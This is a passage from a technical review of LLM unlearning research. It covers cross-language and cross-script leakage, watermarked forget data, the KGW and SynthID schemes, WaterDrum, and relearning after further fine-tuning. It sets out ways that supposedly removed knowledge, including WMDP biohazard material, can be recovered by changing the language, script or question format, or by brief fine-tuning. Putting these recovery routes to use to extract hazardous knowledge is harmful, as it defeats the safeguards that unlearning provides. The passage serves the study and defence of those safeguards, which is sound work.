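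### Facts in other languages

A translation keeps the meaning of a text but changes almost all of its words. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (September 2026), Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues studied whether unlearning facts in one language also removes them in others. They fine-tuned three families of models on facts in one of 27 languages, made the models unlearn the facts in that language, and tested them in up to 174 combinations of language and script.

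To measure what was left, they compared the average probability of the correct answers in three models: the fine-tuned model (p_FT), the unlearned model (p_U) and a model that had never seen the target facts (p_O). The residual access is

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, R is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 25%, so unlearning has removed 75% of what the model gained from the target facts. The table shows the average share removed.

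| Method | Question and answer in the unlearning language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% |

The 111% means gradient difference made the answers less likely than in a model that had never seen the facts. RMU removed the least when both the question and the answer were in another language. This counts against the idea that RMU depends less on wording because it works on internal representations.

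The averages understate the problem for some languages because they hide large differences between them. In the worst case, 75% of the access remained after RMU. The averages also overstate the problem when both the question and the answer were in a different language from the fine-tuning data, because the percentages then often describe small amounts of knowledge. Fine-tuning raised the probability of correct answers by only 0.09 on average in that case. When only the question was in another language, fine-tuning raised the probability by 0.47, and all three methods removed more than 90% of that gain on average.

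Unlearning can fail to carry over even to the same question in a different script. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet, with answers in the usual Devanagari script. In one example, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in the Latin alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari. A developer who tested only the Latin version would think the fact was gone.

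### Choosing which languages to include

Translating the forget set into every language is expensive. In Skow and colleagues' experiments, unlearning in all the test languages also did more damage to retained facts and to the model's ability to write in those languages. They therefore developed COVER, a method for choosing a few languages in which unlearning is likely to spread to the rest.

COVER uses harmless sentences that are available in all the candidate languages. It compares the model's internal representation of each sentence with the representation of its translation, then subtracts the similarity to the closest sentence with a different meaning. The average of these differences, M, is high when the model represents the same content alike in both languages. For a set S of chosen languages and a set T of languages left out, the simplest version of the score is

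$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

Thus, only the best match among the chosen languages counts for each omitted language. Suppose M is 0.4 from Hindi to Nepali and 0.3 from Arabic to Nepali. If the forget set already includes Hindi, adding Arabic doesn't improve the Nepali score, but it may still help with Swahili. So the languages that work best alone may not make the best set together. The full method uses the results of earlier unlearning runs to learn how to weigh this score against related ones, such as the match for the worst-covered language.

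Skow and colleagues tested every set of three languages from English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. The worst set left about twice as much access in the omitted languages as the best set did. For new removal requests, COVER's choices left 7.8% to 27.3% less access than the average set. For Qwen and Aya, two of the three model families, the full method chose the same languages as the simple formula.

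COVER helped less with human translations of real news articles. COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the test began at the start of an article, and by less when the test began in the middle.

Even with COVER's choices, the models kept 27% to 45% of the original access in the omitted languages on the new TOFU requests. So a developer who needs to remove a fact in a particular language should include that language in the forget set, in each script used to write it.

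## What does a watermark in the forget data do?

Forget data picks up a watermark when a developer writes, rewords or translates it with a model that marks its output. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the European Union on or after 2 August 2026 support machine-readable marking at launch. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the marking applies worldwide, and that a press release drafted by a person could pick up the mark even if Claude only cleans it up or translates it.

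Wang and colleagues found that mild watermarks had little effect on unlearning, but stronger ones did affect it. This is probably because of how each scheme changes the text.

### How KGW marks a text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme now known as KGW. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. KGW steps in just before the conversion. For each new token, it does the following:

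1. It hashes the previous token, which means turning it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It converts the new logits into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

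A green token k with logit l_k therefore has the probability

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{l_k+\delta}}{\sum_{i\in R} e^{l_i} + \sum_{i\in G} e^{l_i+\delta}}$$

where G is the green list and R the red list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the model considers all tokens equally likely. A bias of 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4, so the next token is green with probability 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 88%.

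Anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. If a text of T tokens contains |s|_G green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. The example above would have 176, for a z-score of 10.7. With the same settings, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted an average of 159.5 in real output, for a z-score of 8.4. They treat any text with a z-score above 4 as marked, and calculate that this would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than the theory predicts.

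Real output has a smaller share of green tokens than the example because the model is often almost certain of the next word. After "Barack", the token "Obama" has such a high logit that the model usually picks it even when it is on the red list. For the same reason, KGW barely marks passages that a model repeats from memory. It can mark a paraphrase more strongly because the model can choose between several wordings.

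Wang and colleagues describe KGW as adding the bias to the red list, but it adds the bias to the green list. If the two lists are the same size, this only swaps their names, and the forget texts change just as much. The standard detector would then find fewer green tokens than expected by chance, instead of more. If the lists differ in size, the swap would also change the strength of the watermark, and Wang and colleagues don't report the sizes.

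### How SynthID marks a text

SynthID leaves the logits alone and changes how the model draws a token from its probabilities. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament, which works like this with four rounds:

1. The scheme hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key to get a random seed.
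2. From the seed, four functions each give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The model draws 16 candidates from its usual probabilities, so a likely word may take several of the 16 places.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs, and the one with the higher score on the first function goes through. Ties are broken at random.
5. The eight winners meet in new pairs and compete on the second function, and so on until one token is left.

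The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text over all m rounds:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here g_ℓ is the scoring function for round ℓ, and r_t is the seed for token x_t. Unmarked text should average 0.5. If all the candidates were different tokens, the winner of a pair would score 1 unless both had scored 0, so marked text would average 0.75. If all 16 candidates were the same token, the tournament would have no effect, so SynthID also leaves a weaker mark where few tokens are likely.

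When each match has two candidates, every token keeps its original probability on average over the random seeds. KGW lacks this property because it always makes green tokens more likely. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. In about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, they found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked text. Gemini now uses the scheme.

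### Stronger marks weaken unlearning

Wang and colleagues tested three strengths of each watermark on the WMDP biology texts, using both representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) and negative preference optimization (NPO). The table also includes the unmarked rewrites, for which they report exact figures only for RMU.

| Forget data | RMU: forget accuracy | RMU: MMLU | NPO: forget accuracy | NPO: MMLU |
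|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Clean | 32.3% | 56.9% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Rewritten, no watermark | 31.4% | 56.8% | – | – |
| KGW, bias 2 | 31.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 45.2% |
| KGW, bias 4 | 36.5% | 56.3% | 31.2% | 46.8% |
| KGW, bias 6 | 37.6% | 54.6% | 32.7% | 46.1% |
| SynthID, 2 rounds | 32.0% | 56.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| SynthID, 4 rounds | 32.2% | 56.8% | 26.4% | 45.0% |
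| SynthID, 6 rounds | 34.7% | 55.1% | 29.5% | 46.0% |

A KGW bias of 2 made no difference to RMU compared with the unmarked rewrites. A bias of 4 raised forget accuracy by 5.1 points and a bias of 6 raised it by 6.2, both well beyond the two points or so by which repeated runs might differ. The 3.2-point rise with six-round SynthID is less certain, but NPO's forget accuracy rose by a similar amount compared with clean data.

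RMU still removed 67% of the original model's margin above chance when the forget set carried the strongest watermark (a KGW bias of 6), compared with 83% for the unmarked rewrites.

Once the KGW bias reached 4, RMU removed less of the target and did more damage elsewhere, which matches Wang and colleagues' claim that both forgetting and utility get worse from that point. But with NPO, MMLU accuracy was slightly higher under the strong watermarks than under the weak ones, much as it was with heavy masking.

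### The damage to the prose is the likelier cause

A strong watermark adds a hidden pattern to a text and also makes the text worse. In Wang and colleagues' samples, a passage on regulatory peptides with a KGW bias of 2 is fluent and mentions the peptides' synthesis, processing and receptors. With a bias of 6, the passage includes the sentence "Also they do many job like job of signal and another job" and no longer contains the technical words "synthesis" and "processing".

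The KGW formula shows why technical terms disappear. Suppose a model is 99% sure of the next token, that token is on the red list, and the remaining 1% is split evenly between the red and green lists. The table shows how often the model would still choose that token.

| Bias | Green tokens if all are equally likely | Chance of keeping the obvious token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 4 | 98% | 78% |
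| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

With a bias of 2, the watermark mostly affects choices between near-equivalent words, but with a bias of 6, it often replaces the only sensible continuation, which in a biology paper may be the rest of a pathogen's name. A list of biology keywords was enough to produce most of RMU's forgetting on this benchmark, so losing such words should weaken the forgetting.

Wang and colleagues also blame the loss of text quality, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the hidden pattern. A further experiment could draw a new random green list for every token, instead of deriving it from the previous token, which would distort the text just as much but leave no repeatable pattern. If unlearning with this text worked as badly, the pattern would be irrelevant.

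Research on image models gives this explanation some support. An image watermark can be a faint change to the pixels that doesn't alter the content, and *Invisible Watermarks, Visible Gains* (2025) found that using watermarked data for unlearning had minimal impact on the results.

The SynthID results are harder to explain. The six-round sample opens with "Regulatory are important because they help with signals", and Wang and colleagues attribute the poor prose to the deeper tournament. But Dathathri and colleagues ran 30 rounds without a measurable loss of quality. They also describe a version that distorts text, but it has more than two candidates in each match, whereas Wang and colleagues describe matches between pairs. Their set-up may have differed in some other way, or the samples may be unusual. Either way, the six-round result is weak evidence about text from Gemini, whose watermark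 has passed much larger tests of quality.

### Does the unlearned model carry the watermark?

Wang and colleagues measured what their models had forgotten but didn't run a watermark detector on them, so it remains unknown whether unlearning with marked text leaves a trace of the mark in the model.

Unlearning watermarked text with NPO might leave a detectable trace in the model. NPO lowers the probability of the tokens in the forget set, and most tokens in a KGW-marked text are green. If this carried over to other texts, the unlearned model would choose slightly too many red tokens, and someone with the key could detect this as an unusually negative z-score. The effect of RMU is harder to predict because its loss doesn't use the model's output probabilities.

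Ordinary training on watermarked text does leave a trace. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used one model to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, with a KGW watermark at a bias of 3. They mixed these with unmarked ones in various proportions and fine-tuned a second model on each mixture. Even when only 5% of the data was marked, they could detect that the second model had been trained on marked text, with a p-value below 0.00001. This test required access to the model's predictions but not to the training texts. When they could only read the model's answers, at least 10% of the data had to be marked for them to detect it.

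Running the usual detector on the model's output was not enough, because each preceding token or group of tokens has its own green list. Learning to prefer green tokens after one group does not teach the model which tokens are green after another. Sander and colleagues fed other watermarked texts through the model and checked whether its prediction at each position was green. This focuses the test on word sequences likely to have appeared in training.

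The p-value depended heavily on how many preceding tokens the hash used. With fully marked training data and 30,000 generated tokens, it was typically about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. The KGW version that Wang and colleagues describe uses one token, which makes it the easiest kind to learn. Dathathri and colleagues ran SynthID with four.

The trace was also stronger after four passes through the data than after one, and multiplying the learning rate by ten lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸. Unlearning usually involves far less text, so any trace would probably be faint. The 800 passages that Wang and colleagues used for RMU contain about 410,000 tokens, or 3% of the 14 million in this experiment.

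Later work confirms that models learn watermarks from text. In *TextSeal* (2026), three watermarking schemes all passed from a teacher model to a student trained on its output. Researchers disagree more about how long the trace lasts. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to write watermarked text lose this ability when they are fine-tuned on normal text. But Sander and colleagues could still detect the watermark after a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text, although the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In *Leave No TRACE* (2025), the evidence survived further training on 2.94 million unwatermarked samples.

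These findings are compatible, because a model may stop producing text that an ordinary detector would flag and still have a slight bias that shows up over many thousands of tokens. However, none of the experiments shows what happens in unlearning, because they all trained models to make marked text more likely, whereas unlearning makes it less likely.

### Using watermarks to measure unlearning

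If training on marked text leaves a trace, a developer can also check whether unlearning has removed it. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *WaterDrum*, built a measure of unlearning on this idea. Here the watermark is in the original training data, and it goes in on purpose:

1. Each owner of some data rewrites its texts with a watermark that depends on the owner's secret key.
2. The developer trains the model on the marked texts from all the owners.
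3. When one owner asks for its data to be removed, the developer runs an unlearning method.
4. The owner prompts the model with material from its own texts and checks the answers for its mark.

Lu and colleagues scale the result so that the model scores 1 before unlearning and 0 if no trace of the mark remains. They mostly use a watermark called Waterfall, in which a language model paraphrases each text while shifting its choice of tokens in a pattern set by the key. The patterns for different keys interfere very little, so one model can carry many owners' marks.

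Watermarks solve a problem with measures that test a model's answers. Suppose two news agencies report on the same football match, and only one asks for its article to be removed. A model retrained without that article would still learn the score from the other one. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether unlearning has failed, unless the developer has a retrained model for comparison. The two agencies' watermarks would differ even if their articles were almost identical.

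### How well WaterDrum works

Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 8,000 abstracts of scientific papers in 20 subject categories, as if each category had a different owner. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on all the abstracts and used one category as the forget set. To check the measure, they applied it to retrained models, whose training texts they knew exactly.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen retained text scored higher than a randomly chosen forgotten one. A perfect measure would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5. In two of the tests, the researchers added copies or paraphrases of the forgotten abstracts to the retain set.

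| Added to the retain set | ROUGE-L | Knowledge memorization | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.974 | 0.491 | 0.965 |
| Paraphrases | 0.960 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| Exact copies | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.957 |

When the retain set contained no copies of the forgotten texts, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, worked as well as the watermark. It also worked with the paraphrased abstracts, because these shared relatively little wording with the originals. On TOFU's question-answer pairs, paraphrases lowered ROUGE-L from 0.91 to 0.80, while WaterDrum stayed above 0.92. The watermark is thus most useful when the retain set contains close copies.

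Lu and colleagues also wanted the score to show how much of the forget set still influences a model. They retrained models on the retain set plus k texts from the forget set D_f, and checked whether the average score M was proportional to the share included:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \propto \frac{k}{|D_f|}$$

A straight line through zero fitted WaterDrum's scores with an R² between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. A score of 0.3 would therefore suggest about 30% of the forget set still has an influence. The best R² for any other measure was 0.69. But this comparison favours WaterDrum, because researchers normally read the other measures against a retrained model, and Lu and colleagues ruled out retraining as too expensive in practice.

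They then used WaterDrum to compare four unlearning methods, not including RMU or NPO. None came close to retraining. Task vectors and a method based on KL divergence (a measure of how far a model's predictions have moved) removed the forget set's mark, but also most of the marks of owners who wanted their data kept. Further training on the retain set and a method called SCRUB kept more of those marks but didn't remove enough of the forget set's mark.

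The choice of watermark also matters. When Lu and colleagues adapted KGW for the same purpose, its scores were even closer to proportional (R² of 0.996), but it was worse at telling forgotten texts from retained ones (0.871). The adapted SynthID scored 0.549 at this, little better than guessing. Lu and colleagues note that both schemes were designed to mark one model's output, not to track many owners' texts. SynthID's longer hash may also have made its mark harder to learn, as in Sander and colleagues' experiments.

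### What a vanished watermark doesn't prove

WaterDrum can't help with texts that a model was trained on without a watermark. The owner has to add the watermark before training, which means letting a language model reword the text. A news agency might accept the rewording, but a novelist or songwriter probably wouldn't.

A low score can have causes other than successful unlearning. A model that produces gibberish also produces no watermark, so the owner's low score means little unless the retained owners' marks are still present. Further training on unmarked text can also weaken a mark. For example, *LexiMark* (2025) marks training texts by replacing words with synonyms. Its detection accuracy, on the same scale as the table above, fell from 0.970 to 0.867 after the model trained on a collection of emails. A developer might also try to suppress the mark without removing the data. Lu and colleagues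 argue that a robust watermark, private keys and a trusted third party to check the scores would prevent this.

The proportional relationship may not hold after unlearning, either. Lu and colleagues established it with models retrained on a known part of the forget set. An unlearned model was trained on every text and then had its weights changed, so it may lose the marked wording more easily than the facts. In that case, a score of 0.3 would underestimate how much of the factual content the model retains.

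Lu and colleagues designed the measure for owners who want the influence of their data removed, which they distinguish from removing knowledge. When the goal is to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, it doesn't matter whose paper taught the model a dangerous technique. They recommend testing directly whether the model can still answer questions about such knowledge.

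## Does unlearning follow meaning or wording?

Wang and colleagues found that unlearning tolerates mild masking, paraphrasing and watermarks in the forget set. They concluded that unlearning is "guided by deep semantic cues rather than shallow lexical patterns". If so, developers needn't worry much about the exact wording of a forget set. But other researchers have found that changing the question format, or training the model a little more on similar sentences about other people, can bring back an answer the model seemed to have lost.

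A method that follows meaning should remove a fact however someone asks about it, and should spare other facts that are worded similarly. Peleg and colleagues test for both by asking about the target facts in paraphrased and indirect ways, and by asking about other facts in questions that resemble the forget questions in structure or vocabulary. Wang and colleagues instead look at which questions their models got wrong and which words survived in the altered forget sets.

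### The same wrong answers

Wang and colleagues took the set of WMDP biology questions that a model got wrong after unlearning with clean data, E_clean, and compared it with the set for a model unlearned with flawed data, E_flawed. Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of questions that both models got wrong by the number that at least one of them got wrong:

$$J = \frac{|E_{clean} \cap E_{flawed}|}{|E_{clean} \cup E_{flawed}|}$$

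The overlap was above 93% for every flawed forget set, and they concluded that the models had forgotten the same things.

Some overlap would occur by chance, because each model gets about 68% of the questions wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.68², or 46%, of the questions, and at least one would be wrong on 1 − 0.32², or 90%. The overlap would then be 46/90, or about 52%.

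A fairer baseline allows for the questions that the original model already got wrong, about 36% of the total. Suppose these stay wrong. Each unlearned model must then lose about half of the other 64%, and if each loses a random half, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5^2}{0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.75} \approx 0.62$$

Under the same assumption, an overall figure of 93% means an overlap of about 86% on the questions the original model got right, much higher than the 33% expected by chance. The flawed forget sets therefore affected mostly the same questions as the clean one.

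Overlapping errors don't show that the models lost the same knowledge. Two models that choose option A for every question will have a 100% overlap in errors, whatever they know. Representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) could push a model towards this behaviour. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that one parent was a florist and the other a game developer. If RMU moves the vectors for both to the same point, the later layers can't tell them apart, and the model has to give the same answer about both parents. On a multiple-choice test, it might choose the same letter repeatedly.

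Wang and colleagues' models scored only about seven points above guessing, so this could explain much of the overlap. Knowing how often the models chose each letter would help settle the question, but they don't report those figures. It would also help to know the overlap between two separate runs with clean data, or between RMU and a method that works differently.

### The words that survive

To explain why flawed forget sets still worked, Wang and colleagues looked for "salient tokens", the words they considered most important for unlearning. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease from each forget text. They compared the words from the original and altered texts, again using Jaccard similarity. The overlap was 89.4% for the masked set, 94.5% for the rewritten set and 92.3% for the set with a KGW watermark.

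These words count as salient only because a language model judged them to be on topic. Nobody measured how much each word contributed to forgetting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may oversimplify the mechanism.

The 89% overlap under masking is also about what one would expect from texts that repeat their technical terms. The measure counts distinct words, so a word survives if any mention of it is left unmasked. With 30% of tokens hidden, a one-token word that appears twice has a 91% chance of surviving.

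Finally, Wang and colleagues ran RMU on the salient tokens alone, and it worked about as well as with the full texts. They see this as confirmation that the core meaning drives forgetting. But a list of words loses most of the meaning of the original sentences. "Mosquito, parasite, malaria" could come from a passage stating that mosquitoes carry the parasite or from one denying it. The list does preserve the topic, so a method that reacted only to topic words would produce the same result. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU similarly, as highly sensitive to keywords and acting like a switch once it detects a hazardous concept.

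The rewrites kept both the meaning and nearly all the technical terms, so they can't show which of the two mattered. To separate them, researchers could test one forget set that explains the same biology in everyday language and another that keeps the terms but scrambles them into nonsense. If unlearning follows meaning, the everyday version should work better. Nobody has reported testing the everyday version, but the list of salient tokens, which is close to the scrambled version, did work. The evidence on WMDP therefore fits a response to vocabulary at least as well as a response to meaning.

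### Changing the format of the question

Ye and colleagues kept the forget data fixed and changed the questions. They tested four unlearning methods on the 200 famous people from RWKU. Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered the probability of prose about each person. Refusal training taught the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about them, and direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer such a reply to its original answer.

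Their benchmark, the Out-of-Distribution Robustness Test (ORT), asks about each person in four formats:

- direct questions
- sentences with a blank to fill in
- multiple-choice questions, which cover the same facts as the blanks but need only a letter as the answer
- questions that the model must answer one character at a time, which cover the same facts as the direct questions.

The table shows how much each method lowered the average probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B. The last row is Ye and colleagues' own method.

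| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| GA | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Concept redirection | 71% | 60% | 24% | 29% |

Refusal training worked best on direct questions, the format used in training, and hardly worked on multiple choice. But the probability of correct answers to direct questions about facts the model should have kept also fell by 48%, almost as much as for the targets. The model seems to have learned to refuse direct questions more than to forget a person.

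GA and NPO did better. They were trained on prose but worked about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank questions, so the forgetting spread to new kinds of sentence. It weakened when the answer used different tokens, as in multiple choice. Training can make "1947" less likely in a text about Stephen King's birth, but it doesn't train the model against answering "A". If the model still connects King with the year listed next to that letter, it can choose A.

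The multiple-choice figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a model that knows nothing can still guess some answers correctly. Assuming four options per question, GA removed 31% of Llama's original margin above chance and refusal training removed 9%, both still well below the reductions for blanks.

The results for Mistral-7B were more uneven. GA and NPO lowered the probability of correct multiple-choice answers by only 3% or 4%. NPO lowered the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%, but also by 72% for facts the model should have kept, so the model had mostly lost the ability to answer in that format.

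Unlearning sometimes does carry over to multiple-choice questions, as it did on WMDP when RMU and NPO were trained on scientific prose. NPO also lowered MMLU scores, which suggests that it may have partly harmed the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general, but RMU lowered them much less. Ye and colleagues didn't test RMU, so it isn't clear whether their results differ because of the method or because they removed facts about one person rather than a whole subject.

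### Redirecting a concept

Ye and colleagues argue that unlearning should target what all the formats have in common, which is the model's internal representation of the person. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), makes the model treat one person as another. To redirect Stephen King to Donald Trump, it changes one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each layer that adds stored information about whatever the text mentions:

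1. It runs five sentences containing King's name through the model and averages the MLP's internal activations at the last token of the name. This average, k_f, serves as a signature for King.
2. It runs sentences with Trump's name through the model and averages the layer's output vectors, which gives h_t. With h_f as the corresponding vector for King and v_f as the MLP's usual output for King, the new output should be

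$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

3. It changes one of the MLP's weight matrices so that k_f produces v_r instead of v_f. It restricts the change so that activations collected from 100,000 Wikipedia entries give the same outputs as before.

The Wikipedia step is slow, but the developer runs it only once per model. Each redirection then takes seconds and needs no training. ROCR had the largest effect in every column of the table and lowered the probability of retained answers by at most 7.8% in any format on either model.

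But forgetting with ROCR still depended on the form of the question. The method reduced the probability of correct answers by 71% for direct questions and only 24% for multiple choice. It also depends on wording, because the change takes effect when King's name appears in the input. A question such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?" doesn't contain the name, so it might avoid triggering the change.

### Training on sentences of the same shape

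A model that has forgotten a name shouldn't recover it by learning about other people. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested this on TOFU. The researchers removed 10 of the invented authors from Llama-2-7B, then asked for each author's full name, giving details such as the date and place of birth. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions:

- Questions about the same authors that asked for something other than a name, for example "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
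- Questions in the same form as the test, but about authors who were never removed, for example a request for the full name of an author born in Taipei in 1991.

In one comparison, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even after 47 steps. Training on questions of the same form about other authors restored 80% of the names after 23 steps. The pattern was similar with GA, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. Neither set restored any names in a model that had never seen the 10 authors, so the unlearned models must still have stored the names.

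The paper attributes the difference to sentence structure, but the two sets also differ in task. The same-form questions involve the same task, naming an author from details of their birth. The other questions supply the name and ask for something else. Similarity of task is partly a matter of meaning, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar.

A second experiment used Harry Potter trivia. Passages about Harry had little effect on an unlearned model's scores, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Questions such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" raised the scores sharply, in some cases above those of the original model. Recovered knowledge can't explain scores higher than the original's, so part of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer trivia questions. The language model that graded the answers may have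 given higher scores for this.

The third experiment used a biology paper from WMDP's forget set. The researchers took the sentences that contained the answers to five test questions, replaced the key terms with unrelated words, and trained the unlearned model on the altered sentences. One of them said that an enzyme "cleaves the meadow lattice". After about 24 steps, the model had recovered almost all the forgotten information. Training on nonsense questions in the same format as the test questions recovered much less. This supports the idea that wording matters, but the altered sentences still contained the enzyme's name and much of the original text, so they were closer to damaged copies than to new sentences with the same structure.

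These findings contradict the conclusion of an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that forgotten material returns most strongly after training on related topics. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models were trained for more steps than others. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On Harry Potter, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text restored about as much forgotten material as passages about the character.

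Neither explanation fits the Latin filler well. The paper measures similarity of form by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filler scores 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, and real passages about Harry score 0.19. The paper uses these similar scores to explain the similar recovery, but the measure hardly distinguishes Latin from relevant English, so the scores are weak evidence. The unlearning may have been so fragile that almost any further training would have undone it.

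### Why the name survives

The paper's account of what happens inside the answers is more convincing. It separates each answer into template tokens, the phrasing that many answers share, and keyword tokens, the information to be forgotten. In "The author's full name is Hina Ameen", the name is the keyword and the rest is template. The researchers then compare the average loss on each kind of token:

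$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{template}}{\mathcal{L}_{keyword}}$$

The loss is again the negative log-probability. If unlearning has raised the average loss to 6 for the template and 2 for the name, the ratio is 3. A typical template token then has a probability of about 0.002 and a typical name token about 0.14, so the model can no longer start the sentence but still retains the name.

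In the experiments, the ratio rose steadily during unlearning because the forget set repeats some wording. If ten answers share an opening, each pass through the set lowers the probability of that opening ten times and that of each author's name only once.

To confirm that the name survived, the researchers asked for the author's name and gave the model the answer template up to the word "is". The unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, even when it rarely gave the name without this help. This is the paper's clearest evidence that unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing.

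It also suggests why training on similar questions brings the names back. The new examples make the shared opening likely again, and once the model can produce the opening, it goes on to produce the name.

If so, focusing unlearning on the important tokens should help. *Learning What to Forget* gives some support. Its method learns how much weight to give each token, and on TOFU it lowered a score for what the model revealed under paraphrased questions from 90.5 to 37.5, compared with 47.5 for NPO.

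### Varying the questions in the forget set

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also tried a simpler remedy: varying the wording of the forget set. GPT-4o rewrote each question in a different style, while the answers stayed the same in the paper's examples. One rewrite says that a geology writer was born in Karachi in 1975, then asks for the writer's name. The researchers discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other.

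With GA, the varied set had several advantages:

- The loss ratio settled near 1, so the name and the template became unlikely together.
- When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, the model gave the correct name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning, and never in later tests.
- After 50 steps of unlearning, training on same-form questions about other authors no longer restored the names.
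- Unlearning needed fewer steps, so it did less damage. The average utility score on TOFU's retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 for the original forget set.

Rewrites by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, protected against relearning almost as well. But utility was still poor even with the varied set. The average probability of correct answers about the retained authors was only 0.06, probably because GA had no retain loss to limit the damage.

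Singh and colleagues found that adding paraphrases made little difference to forgetting, but they tested the models straight after unlearning. The benefit of varied wording may appear only when someone trains the model again or supplies part of the answer.

Varying the forget set doesn't fix methods that only teach refusal. In a separate comparison on the original questions, models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner than models unlearned with GA or NPO, but recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of training on questions of the same form. This matches Ye and colleagues' finding that refusal training mostly affects the format it was trained on.

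### Memory of exact text

Wording may matter during unlearning because it matters when a model first memorizes a text. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100 artificial passages into books, each 100 tokens long and repeated ten times, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then used a membership inference attack to try to distinguish these passages from similar ones the model had never seen.

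With ten exact copies, the attack had an AUC of 0.90. With one exact copy and nine near-copies, each with four tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each near-copy, it was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for one exact copy alone. The model had memorized a passage from different versions of it, an effect the researchers call mosaic memory.

In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much each near-copy adds to memorization compared with an exact copy. They found how many exact copies would make the attack equally successful, and used that number to give each near-copy a value. A near-copy with a value of 0.5 adds half as much to memorization as an exact copy. The table shows results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

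| Version of a 100-token passage | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

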